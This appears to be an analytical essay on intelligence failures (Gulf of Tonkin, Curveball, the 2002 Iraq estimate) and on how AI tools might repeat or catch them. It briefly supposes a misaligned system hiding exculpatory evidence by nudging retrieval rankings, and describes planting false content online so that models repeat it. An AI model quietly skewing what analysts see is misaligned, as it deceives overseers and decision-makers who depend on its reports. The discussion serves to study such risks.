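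To find the slant, linguists could translate a sample of the orders without seeing the program's English, and a reviewer could then compare how often each phrase appears in the two sets of translations. If linguists choose "operations" 30 percent of the time, a translator with the same habits would choose it 20 times in a row about once in 30 billion tries, assuming the orders are independent. So 20 orders are enough to show that the program's translations are slanted, but not why. The comparison requires the original Vietnamese, so the agency would have to keep it with the English.

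## Judging whether a human source is telling the truth

The North Vietnamese sailors whose messages the NSA mistranslated were writing to each other, so they had no reason to fool an American reader. A human source knows who is listening and usually wants something, such as money or a residence permit, so intelligence officers should vet the source before anyone relies on the information.

Vetting covers access, motive, track record and corroboration. For the defense ministry clerk, the officer would confirm that the clerk works there, ask why the clerk is talking, compare earlier reports with later events, and look for the same news from someone who hasn't spoken to the clerk. The ministry's security service might also be controlling the clerk and choosing what the clerk passes on.

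Many Western services grade a source's reliability with a letter and, separately, the credibility of each report with a number. The two can differ, as when an honest clerk repeats a driver's false rumor or a habitual liar tells the truth about a missile. In practice people mix them up, because a detailed and technically sound story makes its teller seem honest.

### Curveball

In November 1999 an Iraqi arrived in Munich and asked for asylum. *The Record on Curveball* (Prados, 2007) follows CBS News in giving his name as Rafid Ahmed Alwan. He told the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, that he was a chemical engineer who had worked on mobile plants for making biological weapons. He said that one plant had begun production as early as 1997 and that an accident in 1998 had killed 12 workers.

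The BND would not let Americans question Curveball, and claimed that he would refuse to speak to them. It gave its interview reports to the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service. According to *CURVEBALL Background* (2005), a memo by the DIA's director, the DIA sent the BND requests for information and published the answers. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the DIA sent out almost 100 of his reports. Curveball spoke in Arabic and English, the Germans wrote his words down in German, and the DIA translated them into English.

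The DIA's human intelligence branch, Defense HUMINT, did not try to find out whether the source known as Curveball was telling the truth. One of its officials told the WMD Commission that the branch was only a "conduit", and that a source counted as validated if analysts believed the information. But analysts could judge only his story, which those at WINPAC, the CIA's center for weapons analysis, found detailed, consistent with earlier intelligence and technically feasible. When the 2002 estimate called him "credible", it apparently meant only that his reporting was technically plausible, though an ordinary reader would think the agencies trusted him.

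Warnings about him had begun more than two years before the estimate.

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| May 2000 | The one American who met him noticed a hangover and excellent English, though the Germans had said he spoke none | The American told CIA colleagues informally |
| Early 2001 | The Germans called him "out of control" and could not find him | WINPAC saw the messages, but analysts outside the CIA did not |
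| 2001 | Satellite images showed a wall across the route he said the trailers took | Analysts guessed that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive satellites |
| April 2002 | A second foreign service said that some of his behavior was typical of fabricators | WINPAC kept its confidence in him, and that service officially still backed his reporting |
| January 2003 | The CIA's Berlin station reported that nobody had been able to verify his information | Powell used it at the United Nations nine days later |

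In December 2002, Margaret Henoch, a manager in the European division of the CIA's clandestine service, told a meeting that Curveball had shared more while he needed help to settle in Germany and less once he had it. A WINPAC analyst answered that his information was detailed, accurate and corroborated. Henoch thought the corroboration showed only that he had been to the places he described, and asked whether he could have learned the rest from public material. The official who had called the meeting regarded the analyst as the "master of the case", and the analyst's view prevailed. The next day the BND again refused access to Curveball but allowed the United States to use his information publicly. The BND could give that permission without vouching for the information.

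Participants still disagree about how far up the doubts went. Henoch's superior, Tyler Drumheller, said that over lunch that autumn a German official had called Curveball "crazy" and a possible fabricator. He also said that he later warned the CIA's director, George Tenet, and Tenet's deputy, John McLaughlin. Both men denied it. As Prados notes, Tenet wrote that the German official had since denied using the word "fabricator". The commission could not settle this, but it found no evidence that CIA leaders passed the doubts on to Powell.

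Powell told the United Nations that other sources had corroborated Curveball's account. Defense HUMINT had already declared one of those sources a fabricator in May 2002. It had sent out a notice saying so but had not withdrawn his report or attached the notice to it, so analysts had to remember which report the notice concerned. A Defense HUMINT official who knew about the notice attended two of Powell's preparation sessions without realizing that some of the material came from that source.

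After the invasion, CIA analysts found Curveball's former supervisors in Iraq. They said his office had fired him in 1995, the year he claimed the secret program began there. Travel records showed that he was abroad during the supposed accident. When the CIA finally questioned him in March 2004, he could not explain the wall. Two months later, the CIA and DIA withdrew all his reports. The CIA thinks he lied to get asylum. Some of this was apparently knowable earlier. The Los Angeles Times' *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of ‘Curveball’* reports that United Nations inspectors gathered evidence disproving his account shortly before the war, and that the White House ignored it.

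Analysts who pressed for a correction suffered for it. In late 2003, a WINPAC biological weapons analyst who had investigated Curveball in Iraq argued that Curveball had made everything up. The Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’* reports that the analyst's director accused him of "making waves" and that he eventually had to leave the office. WINPAC also told a colleague who wanted a reassessment of Iraq's chemical weapons to leave. Its managers may not have been unusually harsh. In an April 2004 survey, 17 percent of WINPAC's analysts said some managers made it difficult to publish opposing views, compared with 23 percent across the CIA's analytic directorate.

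The commission's *List of Findings and Recommendations* calls the DIA's failure even to attempt validation a major failure of tradecraft. It also describes the analysts as "unduly wedded" to a source who supported what they already assumed. Both criticisms seem fair, but they don't fully explain why so many warnings had little effect.

A better explanation is that each office thought someone else had done the checking. Defense HUMINT left it to the analysts, and so did James Pavitt, the head of the clandestine service. By Henoch's account, Pavitt told her she was not qualified to judge the source, though he did not recall the meeting. The analysts were confident partly because of the Germans' official support. Drumheller at first thought what he had learned at the lunch was "no big deal" because he assumed the claim also rested on other sources. Some officials knew about Curveball's problems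 but didn't know how much depended on him. Others who did know this said they had not heard about the problems.

### What a model could check

A language model could have read all of Curveball's reports in minutes and listed the details that changed between interviews. It could also have compared the trailers' route with the satellite images, searched public documents for passages he might have borrowed, and scored him and other sources by the same criteria. Keeping the DIA's fabrication notice from getting lost would have taken only an ordinary database, which can attach a warning to every report from one person.

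No model could have questioned Curveball while the BND kept Americans away from him, and a model might not even have noticed that they had never had access. Nearly 100 reports about fermenters and trailers could have omitted the fact that no American interviewer was in the room. Unless the report form has a field for it, a program that compares the reports will treat them like reports from a source the CIA had met.

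In *Espionage in Our AI Future*, Mulligan (2026), a former CIA officer, proposes a larger role for AI, suggesting that it could handle the first conversation with walk-ins, people who turn up unannounced and offer secrets. He also cites a system that told liars from truth-tellers with 98 percent accuracy by watching their faces, though he expects worse results outside the laboratory. That system could not have assessed Curveball, because the CIA knew him only from translated text.

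Fabricators can use the same technology. Mulligan points out that a fabricator could give a language model the names of colleagues, an organization chart and past reports, and get back plausible new intelligence. The fabricator could then ask the model to find and remove contradictions before the meeting. Passing an automatic consistency check may therefore be a weaker sign of honesty than it used to be.

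### How well models detect lies

Models that judge truthfulness from text do better than chance, but not well enough to vet a source. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) combined results from 3,653 models and estimated an average accuracy of 74.4 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Unaided people, including professionals, often do no better than guessing.

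Large language models were about one percentage point less accurate than simple statistical methods, though the literature search ended in March 2025 and newer models might do better. Only about 12 percent of the studies used statements whose truth the researchers could fully verify. The most common task was spotting fake reviews, which are very different from an Iraqi engineer's account of a weapons plant. Accuracy fell by nearly five points when researchers tested a model on a different dataset.

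Even a test with 74 percent accuracy would wrongly flag many honest sources, because most sources are probably not fabricators. If 10 of 100 sources were fabricators and the test were equally accurate for fabricators and honest sources, it would flag about 7 fabricators and 23 honest sources. An agency that dropped everyone flagged would lose about three honest sources for each fabricator it removed.

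Markowitz and Levine (2026), in *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, tested four language models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 700 statements, half of them true. The statements came from hotel reviews, opinions about friends, court trials and interviews with students about cheating. The researchers told the models to follow one of seven theories of lying, and in half the runs also gave them passages from the relevant research. Across 39,200 judgments the models were right 54.6 percent of the time, and the extra passages made no difference to accuracy.

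The choice of theory, however, changed how often the models judged statements truthful. They judged 32 percent truthful under a theory that liars avoid details others could check, and 88 percent under a theory that people are honest by default. Accuracy varied by only about eight points across the seven theories. Markowitz and Levine conclude that a theory mostly gave the models a rule for judging statements whose text offered little evidence.

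The most accurate theory, at 58.8 percent, treats rich detail and complications as signs of honesty. Curveball would probably have seemed honest by that standard. He had described production processes, equipment and personnel at length, and WINPAC gave that detail as one of its main reasons for trusting him.

### Repetition and planted content

The source of a claim also affects whether a model accepts it. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 openly available models pairs of conflicting facts about invented people, places and things, and attributed each version to a made-up source. Most models favored government agencies and newspapers over individuals and social media accounts. Repeating the less credible source's version could reverse that preference. Extra training reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79 percent. Most models rarely chose "can't be answered",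 although neither version could be verified.

Curveball's reports had both advantages. They carried a government agency's label, and there were nearly 100 of them. The three other sources who seemed to confirm that the mobile plants existed had supplied one report each. A model with these habits could easily have overrated him.

A hostile government could exploit the same habits by planting a claim on many websites for a chatbot to find and repeat as fact. Schuster and colleagues connect their result to disinformation that NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, documented in 2024. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) found that Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok relied on the fewest distinct websites of the search tools it compared. A single planted page could therefore carry more weight in their answers. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) found that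 models which read images as well as text have built-in credibility ratings for news outlets, and warns that someone could use these to make false content seem credible or to suppress true content. A forged page with a trusted outlet's branding might be enough to get a false claim accepted.

These experiments show how planted material could get through, but not how often it would mislead an analyst. The danger for source vetting is false corroboration. A fabricator could read a planted story and repeat it to an intelligence officer, and a model could then find the same story online and report that open sources support the fabricator. Henoch raised a similar possibility in 2002 about Curveball and public material.

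### How a credibility score could be slanted

Suppose a tool scores sources from 0 to 100 and sends analysts only the reports of those who score at least 60. Of 200 sources on a suspected weapons program, half say it exists and half say it doesn't. Scores in both groups are spread evenly between 40 and 80, so analysts see 50 reports from each. If the tool adds 4 points to the score of every source who says the program exists and subtracts 4 from the score of every source who denies it, analysts see 60 reports that the program exists and 40 that it doesn't.

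Each change would be easy to defend, as with the slanted translations. One source might gain points for technical detail and another for a job title that suggests access, while a third might lose points for vagueness.

A tool that gives detailed reports higher scores may favor alarming ones without anyone intending it, because someone who describes a secret factory can give more detail than someone who says there isn't one. Before the Iraq war, several human sources said that Iraq had no banned weapons, and analysts tended to dismiss such reports as disinformation. A model trained on those analysts' ratings could learn to dismiss similar reports.

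Later reports would use the score without giving the reasoning behind it. An analyst might write "a reliable source", a colleague might cite that report, and the phrase might end up supporting a conclusion in an intelligence estimate. The tool might then count the upgraded sources' agreement with one another as part of their track records and raise their scores again.

An accuracy test might miss the slant. In Markowitz and Levine's experiment, large changes in how trusting the models were had little effect on accuracy. Reviewers could instead write pairs of reports with the same source description and amount of detail, one saying a site makes weapons and the other saying it makes fertilizer. If the tool regularly scores the weapons version higher, it is slanted.

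### Whether a machine would have caught Curveball

A consistent machine check might have exposed Curveball sooner. A program would apply the same test to a favorite source as to any other, and no manager could accuse it of causing trouble. It might also be less influenced by a source's reputation. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) found that labels naming the source affected people's judgments of faulty arguments more than language models' judgments. By the end of 2001, a program with access to the CIA's files could have listed the wall, the unexpected English and the Germans' trouble finding him together.

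But WINPAC's analysts already knew about the wall and had explained it away, and they would probably have done the same with a computer's warning. The list would have been more useful to the other agencies working on the estimate, because the CIA had not shared its operational messages about Curveball with them. To help those agencies, the program would have needed the CIA's permission to read the messages and show outsiders the results, which an agency that protects its sources might well refuse.

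The CIA got the evidence that proved Curveball was lying, from his supervisors and travel records, only after the invasion. In 2002 a program could have shown that the agencies had not verified him and that parts of his story conflicted with satellite images. That would have justified replacing "credible" with "unverified" in the estimate, and might have led someone to insist on interviewing him before Powell spoke.

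## Choosing and combining reports into one picture

Translation and source vetting deal with one report at a time. An analyst must then choose which reports on a subject to use (selection) and work out what they mean together (fusion). Accurate reports from honest sources can still produce a false picture if the analyst leaves out reports that support a different conclusion or counts the same evidence several times.

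### The intercepts the NSA left out

In the days after the supposed attack of 4 August 1964, the NSA issued five summary and situation reports on the Gulf of Tonkin. In the third, the agency claimed that North Vietnamese messages "demonstrate irrefutably" that the country's boats had fought a planned battle with the American destroyers.

By Hanyok's count, the NSA used 15 SIGINT products, such as reports and translations, to support its official version of events. He found another 122 relevant products, 89 percent of the total, that it had never used. In a separate count, he found that a chronology the NSA compiled that October used six of the 59 products that bore on the supposed attack. All six could suggest that North Vietnam was being aggressive. The other 53 included reports that North Vietnam's boats were busy with salvage, that its navy did not know where the destroyers were, and that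 some boats had orders to stay away from the Americans.

The salvage reports were the most damaging to the official story. At almost the same moment the destroyers opened fire, the listening post at Phu Bai reported that the boats it had earlier named as attackers were about to be towed for repairs. In its first summary, the NSA mentioned the salvage work but not that it was happening during the supposed attack. The agency conceded that these boats had probably not taken part and suggested that others had come from a base at Quang Khe. Hanyok calculated that those boats would have needed to travel at nearly 70 miles per hour, 58 percent above their top speed. The patrol boats at that base didn't carry torpedoes either.

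The summaries also didn't mention that on 4 August American operators had heard no orders to attack and no sign of anyone directing a battle. During the real attack on 2 August, they had heard orders and tracking reports going to the North Vietnamese boats. On 6 August, the NSA asked the intercept team on the *Maddox* for proof, and the team replied within five hours that it had none. That same day, a North Vietnamese station sent out a review of the recent fighting that covered 2 and 5 August but not 4 August. According to Hanyok, no evaluation of the incident had ever used this message.

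The NSA released its first summary late on 4 August, Washington time, after McNamara had already decided that the air strikes should go ahead, so the summaries can't explain that decision. They may have helped officials stay sure of it while Congress considered the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution. Hanyok writes that the NSA later drew on the chronology to answer Senate inquiries in 1968 and 1975, and that it did not offer the senators the other 90 percent.

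### Whether the NSA slanted the record on purpose

Hanyok calls the summaries "deliberately skewed". Tired staff and inexperienced linguists might explain a bad translation on the night but not, he argues, a one-sided chronology two months later. He found no document ordering the omissions, and he accepts the staff's denials that the administration had pressed them for a particular answer. He thinks they believed the attack had happened and explained away the evidence against it.

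In his 2005 rebuttal for the NSA, Louis Giles agrees that no attack took place but denies that the agency skewed anything. He says it sent all its reports to the CIA, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the DIA, and quotes an NSA manager who recalled that officials wanted to do their own analysis. He also argues that the NSA could not contradict sailors who said they had been attacked, and that a lack of intercepted orders doesn't prove there was no battle. He describes the chronology as an internal history with few readers.

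In his reply, Hanyok cites a memo of 31 August 1964 in which the chronology's compiler proposed a joint review to the directors of the NSA and the DIA, which doesn't sound like an internal history. Giles had also read the NSA's phrase "actual attack" for 2 August as a sign of doubt, but Hanyok points out that the same summary refers to "actual" North Vietnamese involvement on 4 August.

Giles's best point is probably the one about distribution, and Hanyok hardly answers it. A CIA analyst who had the full set of reports could have learned of the salvage work. But a cabinet secretary who read that the evidence was irrefutable had little reason to ask for more, and the summaries did not cite their source reports, although such summaries were supposed to. The word "irrefutably" is also hard to reconcile with Giles's claim that the NSA had consistently treated the intercepts as inconclusive since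 5 August.

The evidence about motive is weaker. Someone chose those six products, but a person certain of the attack could honestly have thought that reports about towing were irrelevant. In his reply, even Hanyok claims only "most likely deliberate".

### Layering

Analysts also combine new reports with judgments that they or their colleagues have already made. The Senate committee that investigated the Iraq estimate called it "layering" when analysts build an assessment mainly on earlier judgments, with little new reporting. It considered layering legitimate and often useful, as long as analysts carry the uncertainty of each earlier judgment into the new one. The agencies sometimes failed to do this in the Iraq estimate.

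The committee's clearest example is the judgment that Iraq had resumed making chemical weapons and held a large stockpile. This depended largely on an earlier judgment that Iraq might have been moving chemical weapons in the spring of 2002. That judgment depended largely on another, that a particular kind of tanker truck was a possible sign of chemical or biological weapons activity. Readers of the estimate were told that the stockpile was growing, but could not tell how much that conclusion depended on how analysts had interpreted the truck.

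Suppose a conclusion rests on three steps, each 70 percent likely if the step before it is right, and has no other support. The chance that all three hold is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 percent. In Directive 203's vocabulary, a 70 percent chance is "likely" and a 34 percent chance is "unlikely." An analyst who treats each step as settled before taking the next will still call the conclusion "likely."

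Layering is worse when analysts also use their conclusion to interpret new evidence. The WMD Commission found that when Iraq said its aluminum tubes were for rockets, analysts took this as a "cover story" for a nuclear program. Evidence against the theory then seemed to confirm it too, so hardly anything could have disproved it.

An AI tool that searches finished assessments along with raw reports could speed up layering, in which analysts build new judgments on old ones. Old assessments often use the same terms as an analyst's question, so they may rank above the intercepts and source reports behind them. A tool could also help by tracing each judgment back to its original evidence, but only if the earlier assessments cited their sources.

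### How an AI tool selects reports

An AI research tool typically starts with a query, which it may reword before searching. It turns the query and every stored passage into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then ranks the passages by how close their numbers are to the query's. It keeps only the top passages, perhaps 10 or 20, because reading more takes time and money. A language model then reads those passages and combines them into an answer. This step is called synthesis.

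If the NSA had had such a tool in 1964 and someone had asked it for evidence of the attack on the destroyers, Phu Bai's alert and the combined translation would probably have ranked near the top, because they mentioned military operations and lost ships. Messages about fuel and towing would have ranked lower, because little in their wording connects them with a battle. If it returned only the top six results, the tool could have picked much the same products as the October chronology, even with no bias toward supporting the Navy. It would also have missed the silence on 4 August, because it could only retrieve messages.

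A different query, such as "What was each North Vietnamese boat doing that night?", would probably have brought up the salvage work. People can make the same mistake when they set the questions for spies. The Senate committee found that the guidance for human intelligence collectors before the Iraq war was based on the assumption that Iraq had banned weapons. It included questions about the weapons' production and location but no instruction to find out whether they existed.

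A slanted tool could do a lot of damage by slightly changing the scores of passages near the cut-off. Suppose it uses only the top twenty passages, and the twentieth scores 0.712 while the twenty-first scores 0.709. A tiny adjustment swaps them, and the analyst never sees the one that dropped out. The tool's answer may still contain no false sentences and cite every source correctly. A misaligned system could deliberately hide evidence of a peaceful explanation this way, but a ranking method that merely favors dramatic language could also hide it.

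More slant can enter when the model combines passages that disagree. Schuster and colleagues found that repetition can sway a model's answer. The order of the passages might also affect the answer, which testers can check by shuffling the same passages and running the question again.

A reviewer could check the selection by reading a random sample of the reports the tool rejected. If 5 percent of the rejected reports contradict the answer, a sample of 60 has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. The agency would need to keep a record of each search, including the passages below the cut-off.

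### Why omissions are hard to find

A reviewer can look up each sentence in a summary to see whether it is false, which takes at most 20 checks for a 20-sentence summary. To find out what was missing from the Tonkin summaries, a reviewer would have had to read all 137 products and decide which ones mattered.

Some of the most useful recent evidence on omissions by AI comes from medicine, where language models now draft consultation notes and summarize patient records. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch et al., 2026) reports that omission is the most common failure found in evaluations of such summaries. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham et al., 2026) cites three audits of AI-drafted notes in which omissions made up 54 to 86 percent of all errors.

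Fox and colleagues then tested whether a second language model could catch the omissions. They made nearly 500 pairs of notes, identical except that one note in each pair had a fact removed, added or altered. The checking model read the transcript of the consultation and judged each note. Eight versions of the checker ranked the flawed note below the sound one 79 to 94 percent of the time when a fact had been added or altered, but only 50 to 63 percent of the time when one had been removed. Guessing would score 50 percent. These checkers ran without extra time to reason. A checker from another company did somewhat better on single notes, but it was also much weaker on omissions.

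Human reviewers may not have this weakness. In an earlier study that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors, though they caught only a quarter to a third of each. The task was different, so the comparison is rough.

Models have trouble noticing deletions even when they have the original text. According to Fox and colleagues' summary of *AbsenceBench* (2025), models comparing an original document with an edited copy were good at finding insertions, but their scores fell by an average of 57 percent on deletions. One proposed reason is that a language model works by relating pieces of text to one another, and a deleted passage leaves no text to relate to.

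The model got better at catching omissions when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked whether each one appeared in the note. The more sensitive of two such methods caught 37 percent of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6 percent of the complete ones. Both methods failed when another part of the note still mentioned the missing fact. They would have had similar trouble with the NSA's first summary, which mentioned the salvage work and left out only how long it lasted.

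For intelligence, a checker would also have to identify which facts matter, since no summary can include everything in 137 products. Lin and colleagues trained a program on summaries that clinicians had written before language models were common. It learned which sentences clinicians tend to include and flagged similar ones that an AI summary had left out, for no more than 13 cents per summary. An intelligence agency could train one on its past assessments, but the program would also learn to overlook what the analysts overlooked. A program trained on the NSA's summaries of August 1964 might have treated salvage reports as unimportant.

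### Five reports that count as one

Correlated error occurs when several reports contain the same mistake because they share a source or a tool.

Say an analyst thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a neighboring country is preparing an attack. Five reports then arrive suggesting that it is. Each is weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which means the report is 1.5 times as likely to appear if the country is preparing an attack as if it isn't.

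The calculation is easiest in odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. A probability of 10 percent gives odds of 10 to 90, or 1/9. Each independent report multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio. The final probability is the final odds divided by one plus the final odds.

- **Five independent reports:** 1/9 × 1.5⁵ = 1/9 × 7.59 = 0.84, and 0.84 ÷ 1.84 = 46 percent.
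- **Five reports that reflect one error:** 1/9 × 1.5 = 0.167, and 0.167 ÷ 1.167 = 14 percent.

Under Directive 203, 46 percent is a "roughly even chance" and 14 percent is "very unlikely". A leader might well move troops in response to the first estimate but not the second.

The shared error could come from one program that wrongly translated a phrase in all five intercepts as "military operations". The analyst would see five documents with different dates and senders, and nothing in them would reveal the error. Even 14 percent may be too high, because if the program would have written "military operations" whatever the intercepts said, the reports provide no evidence and the chance is still 10 percent.

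### Whether different companies' models make different mistakes

The CIA plans to buy models from several companies, so it could give each of the five intercepts to a different one. This would bring the agency closer to the 46 percent case if the models made unrelated mistakes, but studies have found that models from different companies often make the same ones.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models on two collections of test results. When both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time in one collection and 60 percent in the other, at least about double the rate expected by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, so a second good model may be less likely to catch the first one's mistakes, although there will be fewer of them.

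AI models can also be confident in mistakes they share. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) gave 46 difficult questions to one OpenAI model and three of Anthropic's Claude models. There were six questions that all four got wrong. The OpenAI and Claude models sometimes chose the same wrong answer with high confidence, though there were too few cases to rule out chance.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) tested a task closer to an intelligence analyst's work, asking models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to forecast 568 yes-or-no questions whose answers were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly. He cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. All three models also overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. If an analyst asked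 "Will this country attack?", that bias would make an attack seem more likely than it is.

The 0.77 correlation probably overstates how much the models share actual faults. A surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction, so some of the correlation would appear even if the models reasoned independently. The models are also old now.

Other researchers have estimated how many independent opinions a group of models is worth. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) used nine models from seven families of related models to judge how one statement relates to another. The nine provided about as much information as two independent votes. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used models to check labels on shopping products, found that 21 model versions were worth about 2.6 independent votes. The correlation between errors was 0.53 for models from the same family and 0.34 for models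 from different families, so mixing families does help. The full panel also did better than any single member.

*SynthAVE* uses a formula for the effective number of votes, n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r), where n is the number of models and r is the average correlation between their errors. The formula can roughly estimate how many independent reports the five reports would count as if a different model had handled each one.

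| Error correlation | Effective reports | Chance of an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 5 | 46% |
| 0.34 (different families, *SynthAVE*) | 2.1 | 21% |
| 0.53 (same family, *SynthAVE*) | 1.6 | 18% |
| 0.77 (three companies, Spiro) | 1.2 | 15% |
| 1 (one shared error) | 1 | 14% |

The correlations come from shopping labels and public forecasts, so the figures for intercepts could be quite different. But even a correlation of 0.34 removes most of the increase the analyst would get from five independent reports.

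Adding more models doesn't solve this. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) shows mathematically that when models' errors are positively correlated, there is a limit to how much independent evidence they can provide, however many are added. By the formula above, a thousand models with a correlation of 0.34 would be worth fewer than three independent ones.

Comparing models from several vendors is still useful when they disagree, but their agreement is less informative, since they may have learned the same mistake from similar text. For the five intercepts, a linguist who read the originals would probably be a better check than another five models.

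## Drafting summaries and key judgments

Once analysts have combined the reports, somebody has to shorten the result. Suppose the full paper on the missile crews reads, "Missile units are probably deploying. We have low confidence in this judgment. It rests mainly on a clerk who heard the news from a driver, and Air Force intelligence disagrees." A busy editor could cut this to "Missile units are deploying." That removes the hedge ("probably"), the confidence level, the source note and the dissent, which help readers judge how far to believe the claim.

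Editors tend to cut qualifications like these first because a sentence still makes sense without them. If the editor had cut the word "missile" instead, someone would have asked what kind of units. Cutting a hedge also makes a claim stronger, so careless shortening tends to overstate claims and, in a paper mostly about threats, to exaggerate the threats.

### The October 2002 estimate

The Iraq estimate was 90 pages long, almost twice the average. The WMD Commission thought this encouraged officials to rely on the key judgments, which had fewer caveats than the body. The document's length also made it seem that plenty of evidence supported those judgments.

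One key judgment was that Iraq "has chemical and biological weapons". A CIA biological weapons analyst told Senate Select Committee on Intelligence staff that this did not reflect the body of the estimate as accurately as it could, and that it should have begun with "we assess". A CIA chemical weapons analyst objected to the statement that Iraq had rebuilt its chemical industry "primarily" to support weapons production. She and her colleagues thought the weapons program was benefiting from the new plants, but did not think Iraq had built them for that purpose.

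The committee mainly complained that the agencies had presented their analysts' judgments as facts. Most of what the agencies knew about Iraq's weapons programs dated from before the 1991 Gulf War. They judged that Iraq was developing a small drone "probably intended to deliver biological warfare agents", although none of the reports the committee received said that Iraq intended this. Even when the drafters admitted a gap in their knowledge, their wording could make the threat seem larger. They wrote that they were "seeing only a portion" of Iraq's weapons efforts, but did not mention that there might be little to see because the programs were dormant.

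On 4 October 2002, three days after the classified estimate came out, the CIA's director published an unclassified paper with nearly the same key judgments but fewer qualifications.

| Subject | Classified key judgments | Public version |
|---|---|---|
| Biological program | "We judge that all key aspects" are active | "All key aspects" are active |
| Chemical stockpile | "Although we have little specific information", probably 100 to 500 metric tons | Probably a few hundred metric tons |
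| Hidden work | "We judge that we are seeing only a portion" | Baghdad "hides large portions" |
| Drone | Probably for biological weapons, with an Air Force dissent | "Most analysts" think it is probably for biological weapons; no dissent |
| Use of biological agents | By bombs, missiles, sprayers or covert operatives | The same, "including potentially against the U.S. Homeland" |

The public version added the reference to the U.S. homeland. Elsewhere in the classified key judgments, the agencies had written that Iraq would attempt attacks on the United States if it feared that an attack threatening the regime's survival was imminent or unavoidable, or possibly for revenge. The public version left out these conditions, so people deciding whether to support an invasion could not learn from it that an invasion was one of the things most likely to provoke such an attack.

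The intelligence officer in charge of the public paper said "we judge" was missing because he had told his staff to avoid "we". He said he hadn't known whether the paper would name an author, and had thought the heading "key judgments" showed that everything under it was an assessment. This explanation may well have been sincere. But the agencies' similar 1998 paper used "we" only once and still expressed doubt with phrases such as "the evidence strongly suggests".

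The dissents disappeared for a different reason. The National Intelligence Council doesn't describe disagreements between agencies in public papers, because they could show the country concerned which cover stories would be believable. The public version said only that "some" specialists thought the aluminum tubes were probably for conventional weapons, without naming the Energy Department, whose experts knew the most about centrifuges. It omitted the Air Force's dissent on the drone, although Air Force intelligence had the main responsibility for analyzing drones. Even the classified version understated the disagreement, because a State Department analyst who also rejected the drone judgment had not joined the Air Force's footnote.

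Not all the changes made the public paper more alarming. It was slightly more cautious, for example, about which chemical agents Iraq was making. "We judge" is also a weak hedge, since it marks a statement as opinion without indicating how likely it is to be true. Better wording would have shown the public that the agencies were inferring the weapons' existence from old evidence and Iraq's past behavior. But it would not have made the estimate right, since most of the analysts said their basic conclusions would have been the same with more time.

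The WMD Commission found many of the same faults, in worse form, in the limited selection of President's Daily Brief articles it saw. Some titles were more alarmist than the text beneath them. Writers attributed information to several sources without making clear that it depended very heavily on one, and they dismissed contrary evidence as deception without explaining why. They often answered an official's follow-up question with another article, so one reader's curiosity could make a subject look more important to the others. The commission thought the daily reports were, if anything, more alarmist than the estimate, and that they seemed to be "selling" intelligence to keep their readers interested.

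### How language models shorten text

The CIA plans to have AI draft key judgments, so it matters whether language models also drop qualifications. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. They checked whether the models had broadened a conclusion by dropping a quantity ("75 percent of patients" becomes "patients"), putting a past result into the present tense as if it held generally, or turning a finding into a recommendation.

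Overall, the odds of a broad conclusion were about twice as high in the models' summaries as in the abstracts they summarized. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 broadened conclusions in 26 to 73 percent of cases, depending on the model and the instructions, while Claude models did so in at most 20 percent.

Peters and Chin-Yee found broad conclusions in 20 of 100 medical abstracts and in 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them. When they told the model to avoid inaccuracies, the number of summaries with broad conclusions rose to 80. An agency that simply told its drafting tool to be accurate might therefore get more overly broad conclusions.

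Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries of 100 full medical articles with short summaries written for doctors by experts who summarize research for a living. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. The experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles.

Not every broad conclusion is wrong, and the researchers didn't count lost hedges such as "probably". The models are also old now, so the exact rates may no longer apply. With the randomness of the output set to zero, the odds of a broad conclusion were 76 percent lower than at a more typical setting. An agency running its own model could use that setting, but an analyst using an ordinary chatbot usually can't.

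*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews earlier research in which models tended to favor decisive answers over expressions of doubt. In one study it covers, models were less likely to explain probabilities when the situation was more severe or the user sounded anxious, and both could easily be true of a warning of war.

Models may also use probability words in unexpected ways. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) lists average probabilities for phrases that GPT-4o used when answering science questions. "Almost certain" averaged 68 percent, slightly below "I think" at 71 percent. Under Directive 203, "almost certain" means 95 to 99 percent. Several phrases have identical averages, so the averages may be rough estimates from few examples. Still, an agency would have to check that a drafting tool uses the directive's scale, because an editor can't tell from the words alone.

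### Three accurate summaries

A summary can keep every hedge and still mislead through its choice of facts. Suppose an analyst has this paragraph of evidence about a hostile country:

> Satellite images show that 30 of the country's 40 missile launchers have left their base. An intercepted army order cancels the crews' leave. A ministry source heard from a driver that the crews took live warheads. There is no sign of a reserve call-up, and the field hospitals have not moved.

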